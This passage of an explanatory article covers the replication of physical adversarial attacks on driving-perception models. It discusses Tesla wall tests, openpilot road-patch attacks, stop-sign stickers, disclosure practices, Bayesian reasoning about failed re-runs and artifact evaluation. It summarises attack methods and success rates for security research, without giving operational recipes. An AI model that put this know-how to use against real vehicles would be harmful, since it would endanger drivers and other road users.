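To separate the effects of hardware and software, Paul would have needed an HW4 car still running version 12. He couldn't have put version 13 on the Model Y, because Tesla had released it only for the newer computer. The Cybertruck also had higher-resolution cameras, and its software could process their images at full resolution. MotorBiscuit adds that Paul tested the Cybertruck in the evening. A wall painted to match a daytime road may stand out more at dusk, so the light could also have helped the Cybertruck detect it.

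Press accounts of Paul's widely reported video disagree about which car ran which software. Supercar Blondie writes that his first car was a 2024 Model Y with HW4 and FSD "v13.2.80", and that it stopped. The other accounts agree that it was an HW3 Model Y and that it failed, and the version number looks like a misprint of 13.2.8. If Supercar Blondie is right, the Cybertruck's shape does not explain its success.

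A painted wall mainly tests whether cameras can tell a flat picture from a real road. It is not a computed pattern optimised against Tesla's network. A car trained to stop for the wall may still miss a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it.

### openpilot, where old versions remain available

The driver-assistance system openpilot, made by comma.ai, avoids many of these problems. Drivers use extra hardware to install it in an ordinary car, and it controls the steering and speed while they watch the road. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) calls it the only open-source production system of this kind and counts more than 10,000 active users. Its code and trained models, including those of past releases, are public, so a tester can run last year's model and this year's on the same recorded drive. Running an old release on the road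 may require an older device.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* used this openness. The researchers computed grey patterns that look like dirt on a patch of road and make openpilot steer out of its lane. They counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds, their estimate of how long an average driver needs to react. On a motorway, that meant moving 0.735 metres sideways. In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, at least 97.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded, taking less than a second on average.

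The team also attacked lane-detection models from three versions of openpilot. When it computed a new patch for each model, at least 90 per cent of the attacks succeeded on every version. When it tested a patch computed for one model on the others, the average success rate was 63 per cent. An attacker who recomputes the patch for a new release therefore loses little effectiveness, though a reader who saw only the 63 per cent might conclude that the release had partly repaired the weakness. Nobody outside Tesla can easily compare these rates for Autopilot, because doing so requires access to both the old and the new model.

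The study is also relevant to Tesla's argument that drivers can always take over. In an online survey of 100 drivers, fewer than 20 per cent said they would take over on seeing the patch 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, even with the most visible pattern. For the two subtler patterns the figure was below 15 per cent, about the same as for a plain road patch. Participants saw still pictures, and the attack targeted openpilot, so the survey doesn't show how Tesla drivers would react to Keen Lab's stickers. Even so, the low figures make the possibility of driver intervention a poor reason to leave a weakness untested.

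Researchers without real version histories can simulate an update. *Beyond Crash* (2026) computed patches on one driving model and tested them on a second model with a different internal design. It tested the second model both as published and after 15 more rounds of training. One of the paper's two success measures reached 100 per cent, and the other was about as high as it was for an attacker who knew the target model's weights.

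This was a mild update, however. Both models used the same type of network, ResNet-34, to process the picture. The extra training used data from Bench2Drive, the project that supplied the attacker's model. If that model was trained on the same data, the update may have made the target more like the attacker's model. Tesla's 2024 switch from hand-written rules to a neural network was a much bigger change.

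### What the official records cover

Researchers who find a weakness usually tell the maker privately and publish later. This produces a useful record only if the maker accepts that there is something to fix. The Ben-Gurion team contacted Tesla and Mobileye between May and October 2019. By the team's account, Mobileye answered that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" because its device had correctly read a picture of a road sign. The researchers partly agreed, calling the phantoms a fundamental flaw in how such models learn, not a security vulnerability.

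The American non-profit MITRE started the CVE list in 1999 to give each publicly known software flaw a number, and an entry normally names the affected products and versions. The list can include machine learning flaws. CVE-2019-20634, for example, concerns a Proofpoint email filter that revealed enough of its scores for outsiders to build a copy and use it to design emails that got through. Attacking a car through a surrogate model works in much the same way. But a car's misreading of a sticker fits the CVE format poorly, because it may affect every version to some degree and no single release may end it. The maker and the finder also have little reason to request a number if neither considers the misreading a vulnerability.

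Recall filings are stricter because a carmaker in the United States that finds a safety defect must report it to the road safety regulator, describe the affected vehicles and explain the remedy, even if the remedy is an over-the-air update. These filings can cover failures to handle what a car's sensors detect. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because their older software could let them hit gates and chains, and it had already updated the fleet. Gates and chains are ordinary obstacles, but a carmaker that regards stickers on the road as artificial tampering, as Tesla did, has no defect to report by its own reasoning.

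UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers vehicle software updates. It applies in the European Union, Japan and other countries that have adopted it, but not in the United States. Carmakers must keep records of each update, check whether it affects any function that needed official approval, and tell the owner its purpose. They must also identify the software that runs approved functions with a number called the RXSWIN, which an inspector can usually read through the car's diagnostic port.

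A tester could record that number alongside the ordinary software version, but it is too coarse on its own. It has to change only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so a maker could retrain a sign reader and keep the same number. The regulation lets officials reconstruct what changed in a car, but the detailed records go to approval authorities rather than the public, so an outside researcher would still have to ask the maker.

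### Why researchers hide the cars

A published paper may omit even basic facts about a test. Wang and colleagues, who tested sign attacks on four production cars, list five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They don't say which four they tested or which one missed the stop sign. They agreed with the companies to withhold these details when they reported their findings, and describe this as the least they could conceal while still protecting the companies.

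There is a good case for such an agreement. The owners of the car that missed the stop sign could do nothing until the maker sent an update, and naming the car would have let an attacker know exactly which one the sticker worked on. Companies may also be more willing to talk to researchers who promise discretion. The protection is limited, though, because someone willing to test five common cars could find the vulnerable one.

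Nobody else can choose the right car with confidence, repeat the two successes or check whether the maker has since fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with the unnamed 2021 car that Jia and colleagues tested.

Concealment also affected their estimate of how widely their results apply. They write that the tests represent at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes all five brands, although they tested cars from only four. Leaving out the untested brand would reduce it to between about 19 and 30 per cent, depending on which brand that was. Even the lower figure assumes that every model of a brand, on every software version, behaves like the one car in the test.

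A time limit on withholding these details would keep most of the protection and do less harm to replication. Software researchers commonly give a maker about 90 days before they publish the details of a flaw. Cars may need longer, but researchers could lodge the car's model, camera hardware and exact software version with a third party, such as a journal or a regulator, and agree on a release date. Until then, the maker could help by confirming that an update had changed the sign reader, without revealing which car it was.

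## How to tell a repaired weakness from a faulty re-run

If a tester repeats a published attack on an updated car and the car reads the sign correctly, the maker may have repaired the weakness, the tester may have printed a poor copy, or the old pattern may not suit the new model. Four tests can separate these explanations.

### Four tests

- The control: show the new system the unaltered object. If the system often misses an ordinary sign, a missed altered sign means little. A sign with a plain sticker of the same size is a useful second control.
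- The copy check: show the remade object to the original model, to find out whether the copy still does what the paper reported.
- The re-run: show the same remade object to the new system.
- The re-optimised attack: compute a fresh pattern against the new system and print it with the same equipment.

The copy check works best if the tester films the object once and gives the same frames to both models, so that differences in print, light or distance can't explain a difference in results. This is rarely possible with a car, because the tester usually can't extract the camera's video or reinstall the old software.

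If the control gives no trouble, these are the main patterns of results:

| Copy check | Re-run | Re-optimised attack | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | The weakness persists |
| Works | Fails | Works | The weakness persists, but the old pattern does not transfer |
| Works | Fails | Fails | A repair is likely, if the new attack was competent |
| Fails | Fails | Works | The copy was probably poor, and the weakness exists anyway |
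| Fails | Fails | Fails | Unclear, because bad printing could cause all three failures |
| Fails | Works | Not needed | The new system is weak, but the "original" model may have the wrong weights |

Three failures are weaker evidence of a repair than they seem, because one bad printer could cause them all. The tester can rule this out by computing a new pattern against the original model and printing that too. Niederhut's own successful shirts served as this check in the experiment with screenshot copies.

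When only the copy check works, the tester still has to check that the new attack was any good. In the roof-decal study described earlier, a transformer first looked resistant because the optimiser had failed. Testing the new pattern digitally before printing it would catch such a mistake, but only if the tester can run the model.

### How far a failed re-run should change a belief

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the re-run, a researcher sees a 70 per cent chance that the new system still has the weakness, meaning that some printed pattern of this kind would fool it, and a 50 per cent chance that the remade object is a good copy. If the weakness persists and the copy is good, the old pattern has a 60 per cent chance of fooling the new system. If the weakness is gone or the copy is bad, the re-run fails.

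Call these three probabilities *p*, *c* and *t*. After a failed re-run, Bayes' rule gives the new belief that the weakness persists:

$$P(\text{weakness persists} \mid \text{re-run failed}) = \frac{p\,(1-ct)}{1-pct}$$

The probability that the weakness remains is now 0.49/0.79, or 62 per cent. The failed re-run lowered it by only eight points, because the re-run was likely to fail even if nobody had repaired anything.

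The researcher now tries the copy on the original model. Suppose a success raises the chance that the copy is good to 95 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 5 per cent.

| Evidence | Belief that the weakness persists |
|---|---|
| None yet | 70% |
| Re-run failed, copy unchecked | 62% |
| Re-run failed, copy also failed on the original model | 69% |
| Re-run failed, copy worked on the original model | 50% |
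| As in the row above, and a re-optimised attack failed too | 17% |

The last row assumes that a re-optimised attack would succeed 80 per cent of the time if the weakness persisted, and that the two failures are independent. But poor light could spoil both tests, so the belief that the weakness persists should probably stay somewhat above 17 per cent.

The copy check makes a bigger difference to the narrower question of whether a good copy of this particular pattern would fool the new system. The estimated probability that it would starts at 42 per cent (0.7 × 0.6). A failed re-run lowers it to 27 per cent if nobody has checked the copy, and to about 3 per cent if the copy worked on the original model.

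Even a re-run with a perfect copy of the old pattern may reveal little about whether the general weakness remains. If the pattern had only a 10 per cent chance of transferring, a failed re-run would lower the belief that the weakness remains from 70 to 68 per cent. It also takes enough runs to establish that the attack failed, and three drives, as in the production-car tests, are too few.

### How often the materials exist

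The control needs only an ordinary sign or shirt. The copy check needs the original pattern and the original model, and a re-optimised attack needs the attack code or a description detailed enough to rebuild that code. The best figures on how often researchers supply these materials cover machine-learning security as a whole.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined 744 machine-learning papers published at four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They looked for each paper's code in the paper itself, through search engines and on the authors' websites, and found none for about 60 per cent of the papers.

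The team then tried to run the code from the other 298. They allowed an hour for setup and debugging and ten hours for training a model, and accepted any result within 5 per cent of the published figure. Fifty-six per cent of the repositories did not run. Another 20 per cent gave the claimed results; these made up about 8 per cent of all 744 papers. Most of the rest ran but lacked some input or output needed for a comparison, including one program that printed only "DONE!".

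Only 4 per cent of the repositories ran and gave different results, so the survey is much better evidence of missing materials than of false findings. The one-hour limit was also strict. Someone who cares about a single attack might spend weeks on it, and could rebuild the method without any released code. Olszewski and colleagues cite an earlier study of 255 machine-learning papers in which rebuilding methods this way worked for 62 per cent of them.

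Only 17 per cent of the repositories included a trained model, which is the most worrying figure for the copy check. Without one, a tester has to retrain the original model and gets different weights. This is less of a problem for the many physical attacks that target public detectors, whose weights anyone can download. But the tester still needs the same weights as the original study, and Wang's team suspected it didn't have them for Faster R-CNN.

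Physical attacks probably do worse than the survey's average. The team chose machine learning partly because it needs less specialised equipment than other areas of security, but one repository's data-collection scripts still required a $1,000 oscilloscope.

*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,009 papers on all kinds of security from four other conferences. The share of papers with code or other materials rose from 3 per cent in 2013 to 50 per cent in 2023. Over the whole period, 35 per cent of these materials ran. The team could not test another 11 per cent, which needed hardware or a licence.

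### What reviewers can check

Many security conferences now have a committee that examines the artifacts (code and data) behind accepted papers. The committee awards separate badges to artifacts that are publicly available, that work, and that reproduce the paper's main results.

A printed stop sign cannot go through artifact evaluation at some of the main security conferences. NDSS's *Call for Artifacts* for 2026 excludes physical objects because they are difficult to get to the evaluators, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* has the same rule. NDSS also wants experiments to take no more than a day on an ordinary desktop computer, but authors who need special equipment can offer remote access or, with a good reason, a demonstration by video call. USENIX's *Submission instructions*, for another large security conference, allow hardware artifacts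 if evaluators can reach them, for example over the internet.

A committee could therefore operate a lidar remotely, but it could hardly repeat 90 drives past a sign. NDSS already excluded physical objects in 2025, according to the *Call for Artifacts* on secartifacts, a website that collects such rules. Wang and colleagues presented their tests on production cars at NDSS that year.

*Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) presents a physical attack that uses a specially shaped shadow to deceive lidar detectors. Its instructions for evaluators list the hardware dependencies as "None". An evaluator can repeat the search for the best shadow shape in about 45 minutes, recreate the shadow in a driving simulator and run the detectors on stored lidar data. This is a good check on the calculations, but none of the steps involves a real lidar.

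Badges for physical attacks therefore need careful reading. Of the 114 artifacts that NDSS evaluated for 2026, 70 earned the badge for reproduced results, according to secartifacts' *Results*. A paper on the thermal cameras of autonomous systems earned all three badges. FlyTrap, a physical attack on cameras that track a target, earned only the availability badge, and a near-infrared attack earned only the badge for working code. Authors choose which badges to apply for, so the two missing "reproduced" badges don't mean that the attacks failed a test. NDSS accepts no physical objects, so the thermal-camera paper's "reproduced" badge can't mean that evaluators handled the test objects themselves.

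A badge is also weak evidence that the code will run years later. In their 2025 survey, Olszewski and colleagues looked at 22 artifacts with a "reproduced" badge and could run about two-thirds of them. They are moving all 579 artifacts from that survey to SPHERE (2026), a shared research facility that preserves experiments after the original projects end. SPHERE can keep old software usable, which would help with the copy check, but someone still has to print the pattern.

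USENIX went further for its 2026 conference by requiring authors to share their artifacts for a paper to be accepted, unless they can justify withholding them. For a physical attack, the most useful artifacts would be the full-resolution pattern, its printed size and colours, and the raw video, including the control runs. With those files, Niederhut would not have needed screenshots.

### Who gains from a failed re-run

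Repeating a physical attack takes a lot of work and earns little credit. *REAP* (2023), which introduces a set of realistic simulated tests for patches on road signs, calls real-world evaluation "exceptionally costly". Olszewski and colleagues spent about eight person-years on their 2023 survey and write that researchers often value reproduction less than new discoveries. They add that funding moves to other projects and students leave, so nobody may be left to maintain the old code.

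Niederhut believed in 2023 that nobody had directly replicated other people's attacks on object detectors. Niederhut tested older patterns partly to check that the new pattern's high score was not caused by an error in the test procedure, which is a good reason to test them. But the older patterns' failure also made the new pattern look better, as with the baselines in other attack papers.

Someone who proposes a defence has a similar interest, because a weak copy of the attack will make the defence seem to work. Readers should therefore look for the attack's success rate without the defence, measured with the same print and camera, and compare it with the original paper's.

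Nobody can count the failed re-runs that go unpublished. Striking failures do get published, as in the 2017 stop-sign dispute. A re-run in which an attack is slightly weaker than reported is probably less likely to be published, although it would be just as useful for estimating risk.

Replication specialists can be biased as well. Olszewski and colleagues warn that reviewers may favour failures because they make more interesting results. To guard against this, they had a second person review every result and accepted the most favourable outcome. A tester of physical attacks could similarly send photographs of the print to the original team before the test and offer to correct any mistakes.

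### Whether the need to re-optimise makes an attack harmless

Some researchers think this research overstates the danger, because an attacker who has to compute a new pattern for every model and setting may find simpler sabotage more attractive. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that an attacker could cover a stop sign with a plastic sheet or knock it down, though they concede that this would probably fool some people too. A patch is therefore most useful to an attacker who wants drivers to notice nothing wrong.

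Hartnett's team computed patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, three of which they had trained further on overhead images. They printed the patches and hired a drone photographer to film a Jeep driving in the Mojave Desert, mostly from 400 feet up. They found the printed patches "entirely ineffective" and concluded that the real-world threat "may be overstated".

Poor transfer between models cannot fully explain this result, because the team tried each patch on the model it was made for as well as on the other three. The filming conditions may explain more of it, because the team computed the patches on existing aerial and satellite pictures, which differed noticeably from the desert footage with its glare and dust clouds. An attacker who had first filmed the site could have optimised for those conditions. Hartnett and colleagues also say that they did not explore the possible settings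 systematically and that some of their evaluations were qualitative. Their result is good evidence that a patch can fail outside the conditions it was designed for, but weaker evidence that a better-prepared attacker would fail.

Other parts of the vehicle may also stop an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested two kinds of attack on three open-source driving programs in a simulator. Some attacks made the model predict a wrong steering or stopping command, but some of the programs had other components, such as GPS-based rules, that could overrule it. Re-optimising the attack against the vision model alone would not get past those rules.

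The usual reply is that a determined attacker can re-optimise too, and that doing so takes little computing time. The YOLOv10 patches described earlier took hours to compute, and recomputing the road patch for each openpilot version kept it effective. Zimmer (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, also reports an attack that costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to deploy.

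The difficulty of repeating an attack also depends on access to the target. The YOLOv10 and openpilot researchers could run the models they attacked, but someone attacking a production car has to rely on a surrogate model, break into the car's computer or test many prints on a similar car. The attacker may have to do this again after each update. That would seriously hinder a casual vandal, but much less so a well-funded group that can buy the same car and needs the attack to work only once.

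Defences need the same scrutiny. Zimmer also presents a detector for the near-infrared attack. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, is up to 99 per cent on the attack as published. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a pattern that fools both it and the sign reader.
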